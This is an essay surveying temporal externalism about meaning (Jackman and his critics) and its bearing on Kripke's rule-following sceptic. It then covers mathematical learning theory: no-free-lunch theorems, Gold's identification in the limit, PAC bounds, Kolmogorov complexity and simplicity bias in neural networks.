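Temporal externalism extends an idea from the 1970s, when Putnam, Kripke and Tyler Burge argued that what a speaker means depends partly on things outside her head. Putnam imagined a planet where the liquid in the rivers looks just like water but has a different chemical composition. He argued that people there and people here meant different liquids by "water" even before anyone knew chemistry. Burge's example is a patient who tells his doctor that he has arthritis in his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only the joints, and the patient accepts the correction. We say that he had a false belief about arthritis, because he was using the word with the meaning it has in his community.

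Jackman addresses his argument to people who accept such examples. He says that if a community's past and present use can help determine what a speaker means, it is arbitrary to exclude its future use. Speakers take part in a practice that began before them and will continue after them, and later speakers will rely on their remarks as part of its past.

Jackman's account of how much later use can settle starts from the fact that some of a speaker's beliefs and applications of a word are more entrenched than others, meaning that she would be slower to give them up. Speakers reach an equilibrium, which is a consistent set of these beliefs and applications, by dropping some of those that conflict. An equilibrium is accessible at a given time if it preserves enough of the entrenched beliefs and applications and no rival preserves significantly more. Before the planes came, "ave" had two accessible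 equilibria, one in which it meant bird and one in which it meant flying thing.

Later use can settle what earlier remarks meant only if it reaches an equilibrium, or a way of making use consistent, that was already accessible when people made those remarks. The word "girl", for example, once applied to boys as well. Our present use was not one of the ways of making that earlier use consistent, so the word's meaning changed, and our present use does not show that people who called boys girls were mistaken.

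Jackman adds a model of time taken from logicians who study statements about the future. A moment is the whole state of nature at an instant, and a history is a complete chain of moments running from the past into one possible future. Histories may share a past and then branch, but they never rejoin. A word's extension is settled at a moment if it is the same in every history through that moment, excluding histories in which the word changes its meaning. Otherwise it is unsettled.

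In the zebra story, two histories run through 1820. In one, naturalists reach Zimbabwe first, and in the other they reach the Zambezi first. In both, zebras in Kenya have striped feet and those in Zimbabwe do not.

| Remark made in 1820 | Zimbabwe first: the name covers the Kenyan race | Zambezi first: the name covers the species | Position in 1820 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Grant's zebra has stripes" | true | true | settled as true |
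| "Grant's zebra has striped feet" | true | false | unsettled |

Later use helps determine which claim the speaker made, but it doesn't change the animals' feet, which make that claim true or false. Since the first history is the actual one, we can now say that "Grant's zebra" meant the Kenyan race in 1820, although this was not settled in 1820. Jackman compares this with a prediction. If someone in 1820 said that no philosopher would ever discuss him, and one eventually did, his statement was false, even if nothing at the time settled that it was.

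A word can be unsettled without being indeterminate. In Jackman's terms, a word's extension is indeterminate in a history if nothing in that history, early or late, makes it definite. If the Druids had died out before they saw a plane, "ave" would have been indeterminate between bird and flying thing. The same would be true if they had split into two communities that came to apply the word differently, since neither could then claim that its use settled what their common ancestors meant. Jackman treats Newton's "mass" as an example of such a split.

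### Causes, self-knowledge and deference

Temporal externalism does not require causes that work backwards in time. If John buys a lottery ticket on Monday and his number comes up on Saturday, then he bought the winning ticket on Monday, although the draw had no effect on the purchase. Ball's *Relativism, Metasemantics, and the Future* gives further examples, such as a day's being the day Jack quit smoking. Ball calls these properties Solonic, after Solon, who, according to Aristotle, held that we can't call a man happy until we have seen how his life ends.

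A related puzzle is how later use can settle a meaning that a word already had. Suppose Edwin sees his first plane in 1998, on the ground, and this makes it true that he always meant bird by "ave". Then he already meant bird in 1987, so it is hard to see what was left for him to do in 1998. Jackman replies that Edwin did mean bird in 1987, but there were still possible histories in which he did not, and his use in 1998 ruled them out. This removes the contradiction, but it does not show that what a word means at one time depends on later events, the way a ticket's being the winner depends on the draw.

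Another objection is that Edwin seems to know what he means by "ave", although he has no idea what he will call a plane in ten years' time. Jackman answers that Burge's patient did not know how doctors use "arthritis", and that people before modern chemistry did not know what water is made of. If they could still know what they meant, so can Edwin. This is a fair reply to anyone who accepts the earlier examples, but the patient could have asked a doctor, while if the future is open, there was nothing yet for Edwin to find out in 1987.

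Jessica Brown made the most serious criticism in 2000, arguing that temporal externalism does not fit the way we judge what people say. We defer to experts about what our words mean, but not to people in the future. Suppose linguists in 1820 had a well-supported theory of how words change, which predicted that people would one day apply "Grant's zebra" to several types of zebra. If temporal externalism is true, the prediction is evidence against the claim that Grant's zebra has striped feet. But Brown thinks naturalists would have dismissed the prediction as irrelevant and said that the name was about to change its meaning.

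Jackman (2005), in *Temporal Externalism, Deference, and Our Ordinary Linguistic Practice*, replies that Brown has picked the wrong kind of change. "Zipper" began as a brand name and came to cover all such fasteners because the brand was so successful. That success explains the change but does not justify it, and nobody concludes that earlier speakers were wrong about zippers. By contrast, the discovery that whales are more like mammals in important ways gave people a reason to stop calling them fish. A purely linguistic theory predicts changes like the one to "zipper". If a zoologist said that her colleagues would soon stop calling sloths mammals, because sloths had turned out to be cold-blooded and to lay eggs, we would conclude that sloths had never been mammals, without waiting for usage to change. Jackman holds that only changes backed by reasons of this kind can settle earlier meaning.

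The distinction answers Brown's example but not the zebra story, in which the facts about zebras are the same in both histories. Suppose a visitor told the naturalists of 1820 everything about zebras from Kenya to Zimbabwe, and added that their successors would keep the name for the Kenyan race in one history and extend it to the species in the other. The naturalists would have no zoological reason to defer to one group of successors over the other. They would probably say that the name could be used either way and that they had better choose. Jackman accepts that more than one improvement was possible, but points out that each would still have been an improvement. That explains why later naturalists were entitled to use the name as they did, but not why their choice should fix what earlier speakers meant.

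### Other readings of the same cases

Field and Mark Wilson explain these cases without appealing to later use. On Field's account, Edwin's word "aves" at first refers partially to birds and partially to flying things. A sentence containing it is true if it is true on both interpretations, false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither. "Some aves are tasty" is therefore true, and "Aves are found only on this island" is false. "All aves lay eggs" is neither, because all birds lay eggs but not all flying things do. When Edwin encounters a plane, the word comes to refer fully to one of the two, and to that extent its meaning changes. Wilson similarly thinks the Druids' word applied definitely only to things like those they had already encountered.

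Jackman thinks his own account fits better with what we ordinarily say, since we take seventeenth-century jewellers to have been talking about the same metal that we call gold. Iikawa and Sasaki also want to say that a jeweller who held up a piece of platinum and said "this is gold" was wrong, but on the indeterminate reading he said nothing false. They propose that later scientists determine which of the descriptions that people associate with a word are important. Antoine Lavoisier, for example, falsely believed that oxygen is the source of all acids, yet we still count him as one of its discoverers.

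However, we don't need later use to explain what Lavoisier's word meant. He had collected the gas and experimented on it, which already connected his word with oxygen, whatever he believed about acids. It also isn't obvious that the jeweller was wrong, if chemists could reasonably have gone on to recognise two kinds of gold.

The word may also have had one definite extension from the start. Perhaps "gold" never applied to platinum, even before anyone could tell the two apart, because a single chemical element is a more natural category than a mixture of two. Lewis's view supports this reading of gold. It is less helpful with the zebras, because a species seems at least as natural a category as a local race, and in the story the name came to apply to the race. If the name had meant the species all along, later naturalists must have changed its meaning without noticing. Anyone who thinks that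 words always have definite extensions has to allow for such changes, since in at least one of the two histories speakers would have departed from the original extension while believing they were following it. That is possible, but the speakers' behavior doesn't show in which history it happened.

Jackman concedes that there may be no conclusive reason to prefer his account to Field's. They agree about how words have been used but disagree about how much weight to give our habit of reading present meanings into old remarks.

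### Dispositions to be corrected

In *Semantic Burden-Shifting and Temporal Externalism* (2019), Jussi Haukioja looks for something in the speaker that would make temporal externalism true. He relies on burden-shifting dispositions, by which a speaker lets something outside her settle how a word applies. For example, people who use "water" may be disposed to withdraw what they said about a liquid once they learn its chemistry. Haukioja argues that a word is open to later use if the speaker is disposed to re-evaluate her own use when she learns how her community will use the word, and to go along with any of several outcomes. The disposition is enough, even if she never learns this. He expects this to be true of some natural kind terms, such as names of substances and species, and of some proper names.

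Reinikainen doubts that we could tell whether anyone has this disposition. John Locke's response to news from the future about "gold" might depend on how much the messenger alarmed him. More seriously, the news might give Locke a new disposition, and it supports temporal externalism only if it reveals one he already had.

An anonymous paper, *Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?*, objects that Edwin can think his understanding of "ave" has stayed the same only if he had a standing belief that already covered planes, and that he could not have had one. But the belief could be general. Someone can promise to support whoever wins the next election without knowing who the candidates will be. Edwin might similarly be disposed to accept whatever his community works out about aves. Haukioja's account still faces the usual difficulties with dispositions, including Guardo's question of why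 this disposition should be privileged.

Ball's defence begins with how people respond when someone contradicts them. Bob says that Donna might be out delivering meals. Mike, who has just seen her at the diner, tells Bob that he is wrong. Bob can take back what he said, or he can insist that he said only that she might be, which was right given what he knew. Ball thinks that either response would be reasonable and that whichever one Bob gives seems correct. When Bob spoke, he may have had no view about whether "might" meant possible given only what he knew or given what Mike knew as well. Ball concludes that Bob's later response helps determine which claim he made.

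Ball applies the same reasoning to a version of Burge's patient who considers himself an expert and has serious arguments for counting certain thigh diseases as arthritis. He intends the word to cover the disease in his thigh, but he also intends to listen to good arguments. If the doctors persuade him, he will say that he used to think he had arthritis in his thigh and was wrong. If they don't, he may decide that they have been using the word differently all along. Brown holds that when a speaker's intentions conflict in this way, the word's meaning is indeterminate. Ball replies that the expert's later remark about what he used to think would then be untrue, though it seems perfectly correct.

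An experiment that Ball discusses weakens this argument. Joshua Knobe and Seth Yalcin gave participants a story in which Sally says that Joe might be in Boston and then receives evidence that he is not. Participants were more willing to agree that it would be appropriate for Sally to take back her statement than that the statement was false. Ball points out that the story ended before Sally responded, so the result does not contradict his account. But the result shows that people can approve of taking back a statement without thinking it was false, so we could accept Bob's retraction without concluding that his original claim included Mike's knowledge.

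In *Definition and Dispute* (2024), Ball extended his defence to arguments over definitions. The older kind of externalism can explain many of these without appealing to later use. When the self-styled expert concedes to a better argument, he defers to people who know more about the disease, and what they know was true before he conceded. Later use would be needed only where no further knowledge could settle the dispute, and in those disputes it is least clear that either side was right all along.

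### A promise to settle each case

Gary Ebbs argues that adding future use cannot make meanings fully definite, because however much use we add, a word can still develop in more than one way. So three attractive claims cannot all be true: that use determines meaning, that use is always compatible with several meanings, and that meanings are fully definite. Ebbs gives up the claim that use determines meaning.

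In his 2020 paper, Jackman tries to keep all three by treating the third as a commitment about what to do. If I predict that it will snow tomorrow, I describe something that does not depend on me, whereas if I tell my wife that I will bring home some milk, I commit myself to making it true. Similarly, judges have to decide every case before them, even though nobody believes that past legislators had intentions precise enough to cover them all. A court asked whether a ban on vehicles in a park applies to an electric wheelchair must reach an answer and treat it as what the rule requires. Jackman thinks that speakers also commit themselves to settling each open question that comes to their attention, to reading the answer back into what people said before, and to letting later speakers do the same to them. This is possible only if later use can contribute to present meaning, because no one can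 commit themselves to changing what is already settled.

Ebbs also worries that if future use determines meaning, future speakers can never be wrong. Jackman replies that use can determine meaning without every use being correct. Suppose chemists define gold by a test but never apply it to some platinum samples that people call gold. The best overall interpretation of how people use the word is still that "gold" means gold, and on that interpretation they are wrong about the samples.

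The comparison with judges explains well why people talk as if the meanings of their words already settled every question, but it gives less support to the claim that they do. If people promise to decide each case when it comes up, the cases that never come up remain undecided. Jackman agrees that the meanings may never be completely determinate to someone looking at the practice from outside.

### Whether later use answers Kripke's sceptic

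If later use does count, then once the speaker has answered "125" and everyone has accepted it, a temporal externalist can say that he meant plus all along, a view close to George Wilson's. The accepted answer rules out the version of quus that departs from plus at 57.

But the total use of a word, past and future, is still finite. If N is larger than any number that a person or machine will ever add, the version of quus that departs from plus at N agrees with every answer anyone has given or will give, so the finitude problem remains.

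Jackman could reply that the meaning of "+" was settled long ago because quus was never an accessible equilibrium, since no community would regard "5" as a sensible way to continue its sums. This is true of actual people, but it does not follow from his definition, which makes an equilibrium accessible if it preserves enough entrenched beliefs and applications and no rival preserves significantly more. The version of quus that departs from addition at N preserves every application of "+" that anyone will ever make. General beliefs about sums do not exclude it either, since the sceptic can reinterpret them, as he could against Jackman's holism. To exclude quus, Jackman needs another condition, such as naturalness. In 1999 he hoped to do without naturalness. He suggested that the ancient Mesopotamians meant gold by their word because later speakers developed the word that way, not because gold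 is a specially natural property.

The histories of "ave" and "Grant's zebra" also presuppose what the sceptic doubts. In each, a word was open between two definite meanings, such as "bird" and "flying thing". The sceptic asks what makes it true that anyone has ever meant either one. Once we have an answer, later use may help to choose between the meanings that earlier use left open, but it cannot supply those meanings.

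### Histories without futures

The sociologist David Bloor draws a more radical conclusion from the fact that past use is finite. In a passage from his 1997 book on Wittgenstein that Reinikainen quotes, Bloor writes that "we create meaning as we move from case to case". On this view, called meaning finitism, logic and meaning never stop us from counting anything we like as a new member of an old class. Only ordinary causes do, including our instincts, training and purposes and the reactions of other people. Bloor says that for a finitist a word has no extension, or that if we keep the term "extension" we must mean something very different by it.

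Meaning finitism fits the history of jade well. If LaPorte is right, carvers and traders came across a new stone and called it jade for reasons we can investigate, though nothing they had said before required them to.

However, these histories support a much weaker claim than Bloor's. The naturalists in the zebra story had two options, but calling a giraffe a Grant's zebra would have been a plain mistake. In each case, a few continuations were open and many others seemed to be ruled out. Bloor can say that only training and temperament ruled them out, but he needs the sceptic's argument to support this, and the history of words does not provide it. Finitism also has a consequence in arithmetic that is hard to accept, namely that "125" was not yet the correct answer to 68 + 57 before anyone had added them.

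Reinikainen looks for a position between Bloor's and the view that meanings are fixed once and for all. He thinks the sceptic refutes only theories that require absolute determinacy, on which a word's meaning must determine whether each logically possible application of it is correct. No finite speaker could be in a state that did this. An infinite mind would not help either. If Kripke's adder had thought of every entry in the addition table, including an instruction to answer "125" when someone asks for 68 + 57, he would still have to apply the instruction, and that restarts the regress of interpretations. Reinikainen compares this to Lewis Carroll's tortoise, who accepts p and "if p then q" but wants a further premise before he will conclude q, and then another before he will use that one.

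We do mean things by our words, so Reinikainen concludes that meaning never needed absolute determinacy. Meanings have histories in the sense that words acquire them over time, as speakers deal with particular cases. This view accepts the sceptic's result. It explains how a word can be meaningful while some of its applications remain open, but it does not identify anything that makes "125" correct before someone gives that answer.

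Reinikainen denies that later use helps determine what a word meant earlier. His clearest example comes from the *Philosophical Investigations*. Someone asks me to teach the children a game, I teach them to gamble with dice, and he says he didn't mean that sort of game. His request may have already excluded dice, in which case our conversation only brings this out. Or it may have left the matter open, and we now agree on how to take it. In the second case, a temporal externalist adds that our agreement determines what he meant when he spoke. Reinikainen asks how such an agreement could fail. If whatever we settle on becomes what he meant, there is no difference between seeming to get it right and getting it right, and Wittgenstein held that without this difference we cannot talk about "right" at all.

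Jackman can supply part of the standard Reinikainen wants. If we agreed that the man had been asking for a lullaby, we would be wrong, because no accessible way of developing his use of "game" leads to that reading. But when two equilibria are both accessible, whichever one the practice reaches settles the meaning, and speakers cannot be mistaken in reaching it. Jackman may be content with that, since a referee can settle a point the rules left open without having to match any further fact.

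Reinikainen also asks what the claim about the past explains. A historian in the zebra story could report that the name at first suited both a race and a species, that naturalists happened to reach Zimbabwe first, and that they then kept the name for the race and read the old reports as reports about the race. Adding that the name had meant the race since 1820 doesn't help us understand any of this. It changes only how we judge what people said before the matter was settled. On Jackman's account, a naturalist who wrote in 1820 that Grant's zebra has striped feet was right, while on Field's account what he wrote was neither true nor false.

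## Mathematical results on learning from examples

The histories of words such as "gold" and "jade" show that past use can leave a question open, but not how much it leaves open in general. Given the possible cases and the candidate rules, mathematicians can often calculate this exactly.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, use an example small enough to count. A woman wants to predict whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty from three yes/no features: whether it is hot, whether it has a bright colour and whether it smells. These features allow eight kinds of bowl. A rule classes each kind as tasty or not tasty, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Suppose she has tried six kinds and none was tasty. Four of the 256 rules fit her experience, and they differ only over the two kinds she hasn't tried:

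| Untried bowl | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C | Rule D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, bright, no smell | not tasty | not tasty | tasty | tasty |
| Hot, bright, smelly | not tasty | tasty | not tasty | tasty |

For each untried bowl, two of the four remaining rules make it tasty and two do not. After six bad bowls she may well expect another bad one, but this even split gives her no reason to. If all six had been tasty, four rules would still remain, and they would split the same way.

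Each further example halves the number of rules that fit, so she must try every kind of bowl before only one rule is left. Addition has infinitely many cases, so a pupil learning it never narrows the rules to one.

### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer developed in the 1990s, generalise this count. A learning algorithm here is any procedure that takes labelled examples and returns a label for every case. Whatever labels an algorithm gives the two untried bowls, it gets both right under one of the four remaining rules, both wrong under another, and one right under each of the other two. On average it is wrong half the time, no better than a coin toss. The theorems show that every algorithm has this same average error on unseen cases if we weight all possible rules equally.

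Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, applied the result to cross-validation, a standard way of choosing between algorithms in which researchers hold back some of their examples, test how well each algorithm predicts them from the rest, and choose the one that predicts best. Anti-cross-validation uses the same test but chooses the one that predicts worst. Averaged over all rules, the two methods do equally well on new cases.

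All algorithms are equally good here because the rules are weighted equally. If all 256 rules are equally likely, the taste of one bowl carries no information about the taste of another, just as one coin toss carries none about the next. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote a 1995 paper by Rao and colleagues, which described such a world as one "in which learning is impossible".

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, denies ever recommending equal weights. He uses them as a tool, and holds that anyone who prefers other weights has to argue for them. Without such an argument, he says, we could average over all possible weightings of the rules, and the algorithms would again perform equally well on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this only moves the assumption of equal weights from the rules to the weightings. They also ask why we should suppose that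 rules have objective probabilities at all.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend a weaker result that does not need such probabilities. For any algorithm that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. For example, a learner that expects plus will fail on large sums if the target is quus, and vice versa. Every such algorithm therefore has an inductive bias, and no bias is best in all situations. But many standard algorithms also require a researcher to supply a set of hypotheses. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that we can justify these algorithms relative to that set by showing that they do as well as possible with those hypotheses.

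### Examples without end

In 1967, E. Mark Gold studied what a learner could achieve with a fixed set of hypotheses and unlimited examples. In his model, a language is a set of sentences, and the learner knows which languages are candidates. It receives sentences from the target language one at a time, in any order, and every sentence eventually appears. After each sentence, the learner guesses a language without being told whether the guess is right. It identifies the language in the limit if all its guesses are correct from some finite point onwards, even if it doesn't know that it has reached that point.

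Some sets of candidate languages are easy to learn from examples. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, describe a set of two languages, one containing all strings of letters and the other only those of even length. The learner can guess the even-length language until it sees a string of odd length, then switch permanently to the other. But no fixed number of examples guarantees a correct guess, because the next string may have odd length however many even-length strings came before it.

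Other sets of candidate languages are impossible to learn from positive examples alone. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari, 2025) gives a simple example in which the "sentences" are integers. One candidate contains all the integers, and each of the others contains all but one.

A teacher can make any learner fail by listing the integers in the order 0, −1, 1, −2, 2 and so on, but leaving out 7. If the learner never guesses "all except 7", the teacher continues this way forever, and the learner fails to identify that language. If the learner does guess it, the teacher supplies 7 and starts leaving out a number that has not yet appeared, such as 1,000. Once the learner guesses "all except 1,000", the teacher supplies 1,000 and leaves out another number. If this never stops, every integer eventually appears, so the target was the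 set of all integers, but the learner has guessed something else infinitely many times.

Dana Angluin found the general condition for success in 1980. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) explains that each language must have a finite "tell-tale" set of examples that is not fully included in any other candidate contained within that language. The set of all integers has no tell-tale set here, because any finite list of integers omits some number, and the candidate that lacks only that number contains the entire list.

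Negative examples remove the difficulty, because the learner can guess "all the integers" until the teacher identifies a number that is not in the language. Gold found that negative examples also help with the classes of language that computer scientists study, according to his abstract in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography. Even the regular languages, which a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise, are not learnable from positive examples alone, but the much larger class of context-sensitive languages is learnable if the teacher also identifies strings that do not belong.

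Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, points out that Gold's theorem applies to learners with biases, because the proof covers every possible way of getting from examples to guesses. Psychologists have sometimes dismissed the theorem because they mistakenly thought Gold's learner had no biases, unlike children, who have many. A bias affects which languages a learner will master, but no bias enables it to master every language in an unlearnable set. The complexity of any single language is not the obstacle, since a learner that always guessed English would succeed if English were the only candidate.

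Gold's result is more relevant to words than to sums. A child who hears people call only horses "horse" gets no direct evidence that the word doesn't also cover cows. She may get indirect evidence if she assumes something about how speakers choose their examples, as in the size principle that psychologists use. The answer to a sum, by contrast, rules out every other answer. Suppose a learner is choosing between plus and all the versions of quus, one for each number at which quus might depart from plus. It can guess plus until it meets an answer that is not the sum, and from then on guess whichever version of quus departs earliest among those that fit the answers so far. If every problem comes up eventually, its guesses will end up correct. But no speaker meets every problem, and after any finite number of ordinary sums, plus is still only the learner's current guess.

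Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a learner can often go on correctly without identifying the rule. Their learner has to produce new sentences of the target language instead of naming it, which they showed is possible in the limit for every list of infinite languages, including lists that Gold's learner cannot handle. For example, the learner can go through the integers in a fixed order and always produce the second number it has not yet seen. If the target lacks 7, then 7 will eventually be the first unseen number, and the learner will avoid it from then on without ever deciding whether 7 belongs.

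However, the learner in this result chooses its own new cases, and it may end up producing sentences from only a narrow part of the language. A pupil asked for 68 + 57, by contrast, has to answer that sum even if another would be safer.

### How many examples are enough

Gold's learner must find exactly the right rule, but has no time limit. In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced a theory in which the learner may make some errors but needs only a definite number of examples. The theory is called PAC learning because the learner only has to be probably approximately correct.

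Suppose the learner has a finite set of hypotheses, H, and the target rule is one of them. It receives m examples, chosen independently at random and labelled by the target rule, and adopts any hypothesis that fits them all. *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* (2024) gives the number of examples it needs in this form:

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

Here |H| is the number of hypotheses, ln is the natural logarithm, ε is the error rate we will accept on new cases, and δ is the risk we will accept of exceeding that rate. If m is at least this large, then with probability at least 1 − δ the chosen hypothesis is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new cases.

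Suppose there are 2²⁰ hypotheses, a little over a million, and we want an error rate of at most 5% with 99% confidence. Then ε is 0.05, δ is 0.01, and

m ≥ 20 × (13.86 + 4.61) ≈ 370.

So about 370 examples are enough to choose among a million hypotheses. Squaring the number of hypotheses, to about a trillion, requires only 277 more examples.

*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson 2011) gives a short proof. A bad hypothesis, meaning one with an error rate above ε, has a chance of less than 1 − ε of fitting one random example, so its chance of fitting m independent examples is less than (1 − ε)ᵐ. There are at most |H| bad hypotheses, so the chance that at least one of them fits all the examples is less than |H|(1 − ε)ᵐ. If m satisfies the bound, this chance is below δ. For example, a hypothesis that is wrong 5% of the time has a chance of about six in a billion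 of fitting 370 examples. With a million such hypotheses, the chance that at least one fits them all is at most about 0.6%.

Computer scientists call a version of this theorem "Occam's razor", as *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) notes. The name partly fits, because each hypothesis in a set of 2²⁰ can be given a short description, a label of 20 binary digits (bits). But the labels can stand for any functions. A set of a million bent rules that includes quus but not plus gets the same guarantee as a set of a million ordinary rules, as long as the target is in it.

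Infinite sets of hypotheses can be learnable too. Whether they are depends on their VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension, the largest number of cases that the hypotheses can label in every possible way. Rules that pick out all the numbers between two limits have a VC dimension of 2. They can label any two numbers in all four ways, but they cannot include the outer two of three numbers and leave out the middle one. Plus and its quus-like rivals form an even simpler set, since the rivals differ from one another only in where they depart from plus.

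These guarantees do not conflict with the no-free-lunch theorems, because they apply to a restricted set of hypotheses. If the woman with the oatmeal allows all 256 rules, the bound requires about 200 random bowls for the same accuracy and confidence, although there are only eight kinds. By then she will probably have tried nearly every kind that is not rare. The guarantee does not require her to predict the taste of an untried kind from the others.

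### Cases that the examples never reach

The guarantee covers new cases drawn in the same way as the examples. Suppose a pupil practises and is later tested on sums that use only numbers below 57. Quus gives the correct answer to every one, so its error rate is zero. The theorem guarantees that any hypothesis that fits enough examples is good, and quus is perfect by this standard. Its wrong answer to 68 + 57 does not count, because that sum has no chance of being drawn.

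Making large numbers rare instead of impossible helps only a little. If one sum in 10,000 involves a number of 57 or more, quus has an error rate of 0.01%, far below the 5% in the worked example. A pupil who does 370 random sums has about a 96% chance of never meeting one that distinguishes quus from plus. To guarantee an error rate of 0.005%, half that of quus, the bound requires almost 370,000 examples, with the same million hypotheses and the same confidence. No finite number of examples can guarantee an error rate of exactly zero.

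Researchers call cases that differ in kind from a learner's examples out of distribution. Aaronson thinks the most serious drawback of the basic theory is that it leaves them out. The theory is a good model of a student who prepares for an exam with last year's questions, but not of Einstein predicting phenomena unlike any that people had observed. Wolpert also warns about cases that merely happen to be missing from the examples. The guarantee applies to all cases together, seen and unseen. He argues that we cannot validly infer a guarantee for the unseen cases alone, however many there are, without an assumption about which rules are likely.

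### Weighting rules by their length

An obvious assumption to add is that simple rules are more likely. Parisi (2018), in *Complexity and intelligence*, observes that the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4, ..., 13 might list the whole numbers, or only those that are not the sum of four different squares. If the squares have to be positive, the second list also runs from 1 to 29, then skips 30, which is 1 + 4 + 9 + 16. Almost everyone would choose the first rule because it is much shorter to state.

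The principle of minimum description length makes this preference exact. For each hypothesis, the learner adds the length of the hypothesis, in bits, to the length of the message needed to specify the examples with its help. It then chooses the hypothesis with the smallest total. The learner therefore chooses a more complicated rule over a simpler one only if the complicated rule shortens the message by more bits than it adds to the hypothesis.

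According to *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025), the principle grew out of Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of inductive inference. Solomonoff considered every rule a computer program can express. A program of L bits gets the weight 2^(−L), which is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. The learner discards the programs that do not fit the examples and bases its predictions on the weights of the rest. Suppose the clause about 57 makes the program for quus 30 bits longer than the program for plus. Then quus has about a billionth the weight of plus, and the learner will confidently expect 125.

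The length of the shortest program for a function is called its Kolmogorov complexity. No general method can compute it, so Solomonoff's theory describes an ideal rather than a usable procedure. A deeper problem, which Goodman raised about words, is that the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In a programming language with a built-in command for quus and none for plus, the program for plus would be longer than the one for quus.

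The standard reply is the invariance theorem, which Parisi explains with two old programming languages, Fortran and Pascal. Anyone with a Fortran program can run it in Pascal by first writing a Fortran compiler in Pascal. The shortest Pascal program for a task is therefore never longer than the shortest Fortran program plus the compiler. The same holds in the other direction, so

|K_Fortran(x) − K_Pascal(x)| ≤ c

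for every x, where K is the length of the shortest program in each language and c is a constant that does not depend on x. If a task takes billions of bits to describe, a constant of a few thousand hardly matters. Parisi compares this to human languages. Some are much better suited than others to a quick chat about snow conditions for a dog sled. But a proof of Fermat's last theorem from first principles would take years in any language, and the speakers could invent the vocabulary they needed on the way.

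Plus and quus are more like the chat about snow. Both have short programs, so the constant can easily be larger than the difference in their lengths, and the theorem does not determine which is simpler. More examples will not help if they all involve small numbers, because each one fits both rules equally well and leaves the ratio of their weights unchanged. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, calls this dependence on language the main limitation of Solomonoff's theory, since on finite data one could choose a language to suit any measure of simplicity. Musat also describes a 2026 proposal by Ebtekar and colleagues to measure the length of a program given all the information that already exists. That is a sensible way to describe a learner's bias, but a learner brought up with quus would start from different information.

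Aaronson accepts that vocabulary can matter for a small problem such as grue, but argues that it matters less as problems become more complicated, because a speaker of the grue language can define "green" once and then use it as often as she likes. This is a good reason not to worry about vocabulary in science as a whole, but it does not help with a single short rule, which is what the sceptic asks about.

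A mathematical guarantee cannot determine the weights either. *Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* states a version of the Occam bound in which the guarantee is stronger for hypotheses that had more weight before any examples came in. The bound holds however the weights are assigned, even if they favour quus.

### The assumption of a target

All these results assume there is a definite rule to find. In Gold's model, a teacher takes sentences from a target language; in Valiant's, a target function labels the examples; and in the no-free-lunch theorems, error is measured relative to whichever rule is true. The results are therefore about underdetermination and do not address what makes plus the target for a speaker who has only ever added small numbers.

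*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) argues against the idea that learning in the limit could answer Kripke's sceptic. Someone who believes that all numbers of a certain kind have some property can keep the belief until a counterexample turns up, and will need to change her mind at most once. But this assumes that her words keep the same meaning as she checks more cases, which the sceptic disputes.

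Better evidence does not remove the assumption. *Flood and Harvest* (2026) describes recent work by Peng and colleagues in which a learner that sees the steps of a computation as well as its results can identify languages that Gold's learner could not. Likewise, a teacher who watches a pupil carry digits learns more than one who sees only the answers. But the pupil has carried digits only a finite number of times, so the sceptic can reinterpret "carry" just as he reinterpreted "count".

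Minimum description length looks more promising, because a learner can choose the shortest description of its examples whether or not any rule generated them. A philosopher might therefore propose that a speaker means whichever function gives the shortest description of her past use. Like Lewis's appeal to naturalness, this proposal would escape Kripke's reply to simplicity. But it needs a privileged language for measuring length. Lewis can say that the basic words of this language stand for the natural properties, but the invariance theorem gives no reason to prefer it.

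### Why neural networks favour simple functions

Researchers choose the target when they train a neural network, so they can study the network's bias without settling what determines meaning. A large network has more adjustable weights than training examples and can memorise examples with random labels, so a bound that counts hypotheses guarantees very little about how well it will do on new cases. Large networks often do well on new cases anyway, so they clearly have some bias of this kind.

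One explanation is that more settings of the weights produce simple functions than complicated ones. Parisi defines a network's propensity for a rule as the fraction of all settings with which the network computes the rule without error. Following earlier work by Carnevali and Patarnello, he suggests that a network can generalise to a rule only if its propensity for that rule is fairly high. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) summarises later research by Valle-Pérez and colleagues, who found that the functions a network is more likely to learn tend to be less complex.

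Another explanation is that networks learn simple functions first. The same paper describes work by Kalimeris and colleagues, who found that a simple linear rule accounts for most of what a network gains early in training, with more complex functions coming later. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) cites a 2026 paper by Yedi Zhang, Andrew Saxe and Peter Latham that attributes this bias toward simple functions to the way training moves between saddles. At a saddle, the error is almost level in every direction but is not at its lowest. Training slows down near a saddle, so a network may spend a long time with a simple function before it moves on to a more complex one.

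Musat connects simplicity to weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step of training. His theorem is about looped transformers, which resemble the networks behind large language models but apply the same block of calculations over and over. Each weight can take only a fixed set of values. For complex functions, the smallest total weight with which such a network can compute a function f is approximately

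K(f) / log₂ K(f),

where K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity of f and the unit is the smallest weight other than zero. The proof works in both directions. We can turn a network with n nonzero weights into a program by listing where they are, which takes about log₂ n bits for each. Musat also shows how to store any program in the pattern of nonzero weights at the same rate. If the approximation is good at that size, a function whose shortest program has a million bits needs a total weight of about 50,000.

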